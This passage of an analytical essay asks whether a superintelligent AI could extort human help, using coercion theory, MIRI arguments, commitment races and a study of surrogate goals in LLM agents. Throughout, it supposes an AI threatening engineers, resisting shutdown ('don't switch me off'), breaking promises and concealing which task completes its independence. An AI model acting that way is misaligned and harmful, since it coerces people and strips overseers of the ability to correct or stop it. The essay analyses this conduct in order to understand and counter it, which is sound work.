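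Breaking this kind of promise raises p₀ just as mistaken punishment does, and even a system that never made mistakes might have no reason to keep its promise.

### Taking and threatening

Schelling distinguishes brute force, which takes something or removes an obstacle regardless of what the victim wants, from coercion, which makes the victim choose to give way. An army that kills villagers to empty their land is using brute force. If it kills a few so that the rest will obey, it is using coercion, though the deaths may look the same. Prisons can serve either purpose. If they are meant to keep criminals off the streets, success means locking up many of them, but if they are meant to deter crime, success means having few to lock up.

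Brute force can only achieve things that don't require the victim's cooperation. A police officer can knock a man unconscious, but to make him walk to jail she needs a hold that hurts until he moves. A superintelligence could seize a copper mine by brute force, but it could not get a good idea out of a chip designer that way.

Coercion also requires the threatener to prefer obedience to punishment. Suppose a vindictive system values hurting a refuser at 15, loses 1 by carrying out the punishment, and values a person's help at 10. It then gains 14 from a refusal and 10 from compliance, so it would do best to demand something nobody could deliver.

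In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling separates threats meant to stop someone from acting (deterrence) from threats meant to make someone act (compellence). "Don't switch me off" is a deterrent demand, and people comply by carrying on as before. "Help to build me" is a compellent demand. It needs a deadline and some idea of how much help is enough, and the threatener often has to start hurting the target and continue until she acts. Schelling describes a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive keeps quiet because both men know that a dead man can't tell anyone.

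### Why powerful states often fail to coerce

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe, believable threats can fail if the target doubts that giving in will bring safety. The introduction to his later book, *When Do Threats Work?*, reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts. Stronger states in general got what they demanded 36% of the time.

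Pauly attributes many of these failures to what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise of restraint less believable. For example, a state that masses troops on a border shows that it is ready to invade, but the troops also make it easier to invade after the other side gives in.

Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes three ways that even a sincere threatener can lose its target's trust. The first is to attach several demands to one punishment. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they signed. Similarly, a superintelligence might demand that an engineer both maintain its power supply and inform on her colleagues. If she were willing to do only the first,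 the threat would give her little reason to do it, because she would expect to be punished anyway.

A target may also fear punishment from someone else. Iran began serious negotiations over its nuclear programme only after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded. Similarly, if people obeyed one AI system, a rival system might punish them, or so might a government that treated their help as a crime.

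Finally, a concession can reveal something that invites punishment. In the 1990s, Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programmes. The United States and Britain overcame a similar fear of confessing in Libya by privately sharing what their spies had learned, which showed Muammar Qaddafi that they would learn little from a confession. Someone who sent $100 to an AI laboratory in 2025 in the hope of being spared would have the same fear, because her gift would be evidence that she knew of the demand, had some money, and gave very little of it.

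Pauly also applies his theory to Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Japan offered concessions after the Americans restricted its oil supply, and President Roosevelt responded on 3 September by adding two conditions. In November, when Japan was again ready to make a deal, he added ten more. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a war begun by a fanatical and militaristic government.

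Criminals also have trouble convincing victims that complying will spare them. In 2017, the WannaCry virus encrypted the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each one. A week later, only about 300 victims had paid, or just over 0.1%. Many doubted that paying would get their files back, and they were right, because the hackers made little effort to restore them. Some victims may also have had backups, so doubt may not be the only reason so few paid.

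An assurance doesn't have to be perfect to work. Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later American and British aircraft helped overthrow him. Iran still made a nuclear deal in 2015. Pauly observes that targets will accept a greater risk of betrayal to avoid a more severe punishment. The compliance condition implies the same, as long as complying lowers the chance of punishment at least a little.

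### The curse of excess power

Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, offers a different explanation of why strong states' threats fail. A country that gives in once may look as if it will give in again, so it can lose more by yielding than the thing it hands over. The state making the threat could make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return. Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate the extra loss, and so offer too little.

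His example is the crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939. According to Quillette's *Stopped Cold* (2021), Stalin demanded on 12 October that the border on the Karelian Isthmus move to within 20 miles of the city of Viipuri, and that the Finns destroy their fortifications there. Without the fortifications, the Finns would have found it harder to resist whatever Stalin demanded next. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, fully expected Finland to accept. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November.

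In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue that power strengthens threats but weakens assurances, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. They tested this by asking a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. Survey answers are only indirect evidence of how governments behave under threat.

A critic on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, pointed out that one historical data set seems to show weaker states making more successful threats than stronger ones, which he found hard to believe. This may be because weak states make threats only when they expect to succeed, while strong states can risk threats that might fail. The low success rates of strong states therefore don't prove that power itself makes threats fail.

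A superintelligence might avoid the mistake Sechser describes, since it could judge better than Stalin what its targets would lose by giving in. But understanding people better wouldn't make it any less able to hurt them after they complied. Helping it would often make it more able to do so. For example, someone who builds it another data centre gives it more power to break its promise not to hurt her.

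### Whether it would keep its promises

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to keep a deal it made when it was weaker. They imagine a laboratory whose AI could still be shut down. A reckless competitor is two months from building another AI that would destroy humanity and the first AI. The laboratory could let its AI become a superintelligence in return for the AI's promise to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a future humans would like.

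The researchers think the laboratory should refuse. Evolution gave humans a dislike of cheating, so they sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Training is unlikely to produce the same trait in an AI, and once the AI was powerful enough, nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

Even if the AI could bind itself, people couldn't distinguish a binding commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. The researchers compare them to someone deciding whether to buy a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one nothing, so she should buy only if she is more than 80% sure it works. A persuasive salesman doesn't help her if he would be just as persuasive about a broken car.

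The researchers allow an exception for agents that can read each other's minds. MIRI researchers designed FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and proved that two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. But humans cannot inspect a young AI well enough to prove what it will do as a superintelligence.

This argument concerns a promise to share wealth, which is expensive to keep, but the system may lose nothing by sparing people. In the two-move game, a calculating system leaves a helper alone whether or not it promised to, because it gains nothing by punishing her. A system that is unreliable about sharing its wealth can therefore still have no reason to punish anyone who helped.

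However, the argument also weakens threats, because a threat is a promise to hurt anyone who refuses. A system that would break a promise to share resources once people had done their part would also break a promise to spend resources on hurting those who refused. The exception is a system that wants to punish refusers for its own reasons, since it would do so even if it didn't care about keeping its word.

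The other difficulty is that a system can harm people without meaning to punish them. A system indifferent to humans might cover their farmland with solar panels, and those who had helped it would starve along with everyone else. In an earlier example, complying was worth up to $85,000. If the person deciding thought the system was 90% likely to kill everyone anyway, and considered this as bad as the punishment, complying would be worth at most $8,500. It would be worth more if the system could make refusers suffer something worse than death before killing them.

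### While it still needs people

The case for a causal threat is strongest early in the system's life. A new superintelligence might write better software than any human, but it would run on chips and electricity that people supply. If an electrical transformer burned out, somebody would have to replace it. Building the robots, mines and chip factories it would need to do without people might take years, and until then it would have a practical reason to influence electricians and engineers.

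A superintelligence that depended on human workers would also have a reason to keep its promises to those who complied. If it hurt an electrician who had done as it asked, other workers would see that obeying didn't keep them safe, and it would still need their work the following week. This dependence would make its promises more believable. Its demands would be about current work, which it could watch and describe exactly.

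This reason to spare people would disappear as the system became independent. If the system most wanted technicians to build the robots that would replace them, its promise to spare them would be least reliable for that work. Technicians who understood this would have reason to delay. The system might respond by dividing the work so that nobody knew which task would complete the project.

A superintelligence might also find it easier to pay people than to threaten them. An engineer who works because she has been threatened has a reason to hide faults, do only the work the system can check, and call the police when she can. A system that could design medicines or earn money online could hire her instead, as AI companies already hire engineers. Threats would be most useful against people who refused to work at any price, or before the system had anything to pay with.

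People could also switch the system off during this period. An open threat would give them an urgent reason to do so. A private threat to one engineer would be less dangerous for the system, but it would frighten only her.

### Refusing as a policy

People who expect threats can decide in advance never to give in. The usual argument is that giving in to one demand invites another. In the two-move game, helping lowers a person's payoff by 2 and being punished lowers it by 20. If there is a 90% chance each time she helps that the system will repeat the demand, she can expect to help ten times, losing 20 in all. If the chance is higher than 90%, she does better to refuse at the start and be punished, provided the system then leaves her alone.

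A reputation for refusing might also stop the system from threatening her at all. In the worst case, the system has bound itself to carry out every threat it makes. It gains 10 if she complies and loses 1 if it has to punish her, so threatening her is worthwhile if the chance that she complies is above 1 in 11. A reputation for usually refusing would therefore not be enough to protect her. If the system threatened 1,000 people, it would gain overall if at least 91 of them complied. If it lost 10 instead of 1 for each punishment, it would need more than half of them to comply.

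In comments quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Yudkowsky asked why anyone would make the effort needed to give an acausal blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

Refusing leaves a person worse off once the threat is real. If the system is certain to punish her, she loses 20 by refusing and only 2 by giving in. A policy of refusing is therefore worthwhile only if it makes such threats at least ten times less likely. If she would face a threat half the time as someone known to give in, being known to refuse would have to bring that down to 5% or less. A system that could not tell her apart from other people, or did not believe she would refuse, would threaten her just as often.

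Her policy therefore has the same weakness as the system's threat. Announcing it may help her, but when she has to act on it, she does better to abandon it. She could make it more believable by arranging a penalty for giving in. For example, a law could fine companies for obeying an extortion system, with fines larger than the losses the system would inflict as punishment.

Refusing together also creates a free-rider problem. Each refusal helps bring the number who comply below 91, but one person's choice will seldom determine whether it falls that far. A person who refuses bears the whole punishment for her refusal, while everyone benefits if the threats stop. Unless people can bind one another to refuse, each may prefer to comply and hope that others refuse.

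The case for refusing is much simpler before the system exists, since a causal system has nothing to gain by punishing past conduct.

### Pretending to comply

An engineer might instead agree to help and then work slowly. Schelling calls one form of this salami tactics, which means disobeying in small steps. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and no single step seems serious enough to punish. Most commitments are vague about details, so some disobedience is usually too slight to trigger them.

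Suppose that really helping lowers the engineer's payoff by 2, pretending convincingly lowers it by 0.5, and the system punishes a pretence it detects as severely as a refusal. Pretending is better for her than helping only if the chance of detection is below 7.5%. A superintelligence could probably catch someone who falsely claimed to have repaired a machine. Proving that a researcher could have had a better idea would be harder, especially if all her colleagues were holding back too.

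Pretending to comply fully can fail even when the target has given up most of what the threatener wanted. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programme after the Gulf War but did not fully disclose what it had done. The sanctions remained, and Saddam Hussein eventually concluded that they would stay however much he complied. People would likewise have little reason to help a system honestly if it suspected everyone of hiding something.

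### Agreeing not to build it

People could remove the threat altogether by making sure that nobody builds the system. That would require an agreement, which would be hard to reach because the builders are competing, and governments would have to detect anyone who broke it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. The proposal concerns superintelligence in general, but the same threats could be used against an extortion system.

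According to MIRI's analysis, the forbidden step is hard to define and detect. Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help, but a project that reached that point might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react. Sabotage might also only delay the project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI therefore recommends drawing the line earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which other countries can monitor more easily.

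Governments making these threats would also need to offer assurances. A country that opens its data centres to inspectors also shows its rivals what to target, and it will hesitate if it expects them to attack anyway or to build a superintelligence themselves. MIRI suggests research on combining threats with believable promises to share the benefits of AI.

### Commitment races

If a system gains by binding itself to punish, and people gain by binding themselves to refuse, each side has a reason to bind itself first. The table uses the payoffs of the two-move game and lists the person's payoff first.

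| | System has bound itself to punish refusal | System has not |
|---|---|---|
| Person has bound herself to refuse | −20, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Person has not | −2, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the system commits first and she knows it, she helps. If she commits first and the system knows it, the system doesn't commit, because it would get −1 instead of 0. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they end up in the top left cell, the worst outcome for both.

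Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, called this the commitment races problem in a 2019 post on LessWrong. He argued that agents that choose actions by their consequences may want to commit as early as possible, but that committing too soon can lead to disaster. An agent in a hurry has little time to find out whom it is dealing with or what they have already promised. For example, a superintelligence might commit itself to a threat within seconds of being switched on, before learning that a parliament had already made it a crime to comply.

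Being first is not always enough. In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across a road leaves the next driver to decide whether to crash. A driver who wants to force a parked car to move has a harder task, because he must be going too fast to stop but still leave the other driver time to get out of the way. A system that demanded "Help to build me" would also be trying to force people to act, so it would have to bind itself, prove that it had done so, and leave people enough time to comply.

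For past conduct, the race is over before the system can enter it, because people have already made their choice.

### Surrogate goals

Some researchers have looked for a way to reduce the harm from threats they cannot prevent. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can give his agent an additional aim, called a surrogate goal, to prevent Alice from burning $100 of her own money. If the agent cares about preventing this exactly as much as preventing the advertisements, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

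The agent has to treat the two threats alike. If it gave in less often to the harmless one, Alice would go back to threatening the advertisements. To test whether language models could do this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement. In the matching version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to the two versions.

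They compared four methods on three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The simplest was an instruction explaining the surrogate goal. The second was further training, which they tried only on GPT-3.5, using 69 of the scenarios and keeping 32 for the test.

The third method divided the task into three separate requests. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote the scenario with an ordinary threat instead, and then answered the rewritten version. The last request didn't include the information that the original threat was harmless. The fourth method was the same, but used a model trained specially for the rewriting.

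The researchers also gave the models 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to check that the models had not started putting too much weight on saving banknotes.

| Method | How closely responses to the two threats matched | Approximate change in behaviour where nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5% if the model reasoned first, over 10% if not |
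| Further training | Best | About 9% |
| Three separate requests | Close second | At most 1% to 5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues preferred the three separate requests because they had the fewest side effects. The method was less reliable with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Under the simple instruction, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on general tests of ability, mostly because it refused more of the questions.

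The task was easier than a real negotiation because the models could only give in or refuse, and every harmless threat had an obvious harmful equivalent. The researchers had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, because even strong models often gave in to them as readily as to real ones. No threatener took part, so the experiment did not test whether one would accept the substitute.

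An extortion system might go along with a surrogate goal if it cared only about getting what it demanded. For example, it could threaten to switch off some of its own computers for an hour instead of threatening to hurt an engineer, provided that the AI agent negotiating for her would give in just as often. It would need good evidence of how that agent would behave and a reason to change threats, since the harmful one would work equally well. To provide that reason, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to harmful threats, although this puts the person it represents at greater risk if a careless threatener doesn't notice the surrogate goal.

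A system that wanted refusers to suffer would have no interest in the substitute. Even if a system did accept it, the engineer would still lose whatever her agent agreed to hand over.
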